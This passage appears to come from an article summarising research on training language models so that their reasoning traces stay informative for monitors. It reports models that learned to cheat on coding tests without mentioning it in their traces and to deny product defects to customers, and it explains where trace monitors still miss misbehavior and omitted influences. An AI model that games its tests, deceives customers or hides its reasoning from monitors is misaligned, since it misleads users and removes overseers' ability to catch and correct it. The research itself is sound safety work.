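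The reward is high when an output is likely after its own trace but unlikely after the other traces. The researchers cap the reward for the most informative quarter of traces so that training focuses on improving the rest. They also penalize the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace, which discourages it from developing a private code. Training uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one.

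They first applied this to models whose traces had become less informative through other training. One was a small coding model that had learned to cheat on its tests without mentioning it in its traces. Another had learned to conceal product defects from customers.

| Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Answers that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding | Cheating caught by the monitor | 1.4% | 37.4% |
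| Coding | False alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Customer support | Defects denied | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Customer support | Denials caught by the monitor | 39.5% | 93.1% |

There was less misbehavior, and the monitor caught a much larger share of what remained. It still missed most of the remaining cheating in the coding test.

The gains were more modest for a model whose traces had only become shorter. A judge rated how complete and readable its traces were on a scale from 0 to 4. On hard science questions, the average had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss, or less than 0.2 points, while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. The method also helped models that nobody had deliberately degraded. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one monitor predicted from partial traces whether the model would respond safely. Its accuracy rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, where guessing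 would give 50%.

However, a trace can earn this reward without naming what influenced the answer, as the shopkeeper example shows. Suppose a model answers that question four times, with the professor's remark in the prompt each time. Two traces argue for the till and two for the roof, and each output is a single word. The probability of "till" is close to 1 after the traces that argue for it and close to 0 after the other two, so the average is 0.5. Each trace that argues for the till earns ln(1/0.5), or about 0.69. Mentioning the professor's remark would not raise this reward, because the comparison of daily losses already makes the output certain.

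If the remark is so persuasive that all four traces argue for the till, the average is 1 and every trace gets a reward of ln(1), or 0, whether or not it mentions the professor. The reward therefore gives the model no incentive to report an influence that decides the answer every time. With longer outputs, there is more to predict from the trace, but the reward still doesn't depend on whether the trace names a cause.

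Anwar and colleagues present monitorability as a weaker goal than complete faithfulness. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, also shows that monitoring can work only if the trace carries information about the output, but that this alone isn't enough.

One of the new experiments comes close to testing for omissions. The researchers asked a model ethical questions with a cue that favored answer B, and measured the share of traces with at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer. After training, this share rose from 24% to 32%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the traces more than doubled in length. The model chose B about as often as before. The written reasoning may have had more influence on the answer after training, but this measure doesn't show whether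 a trace mentions the cue.
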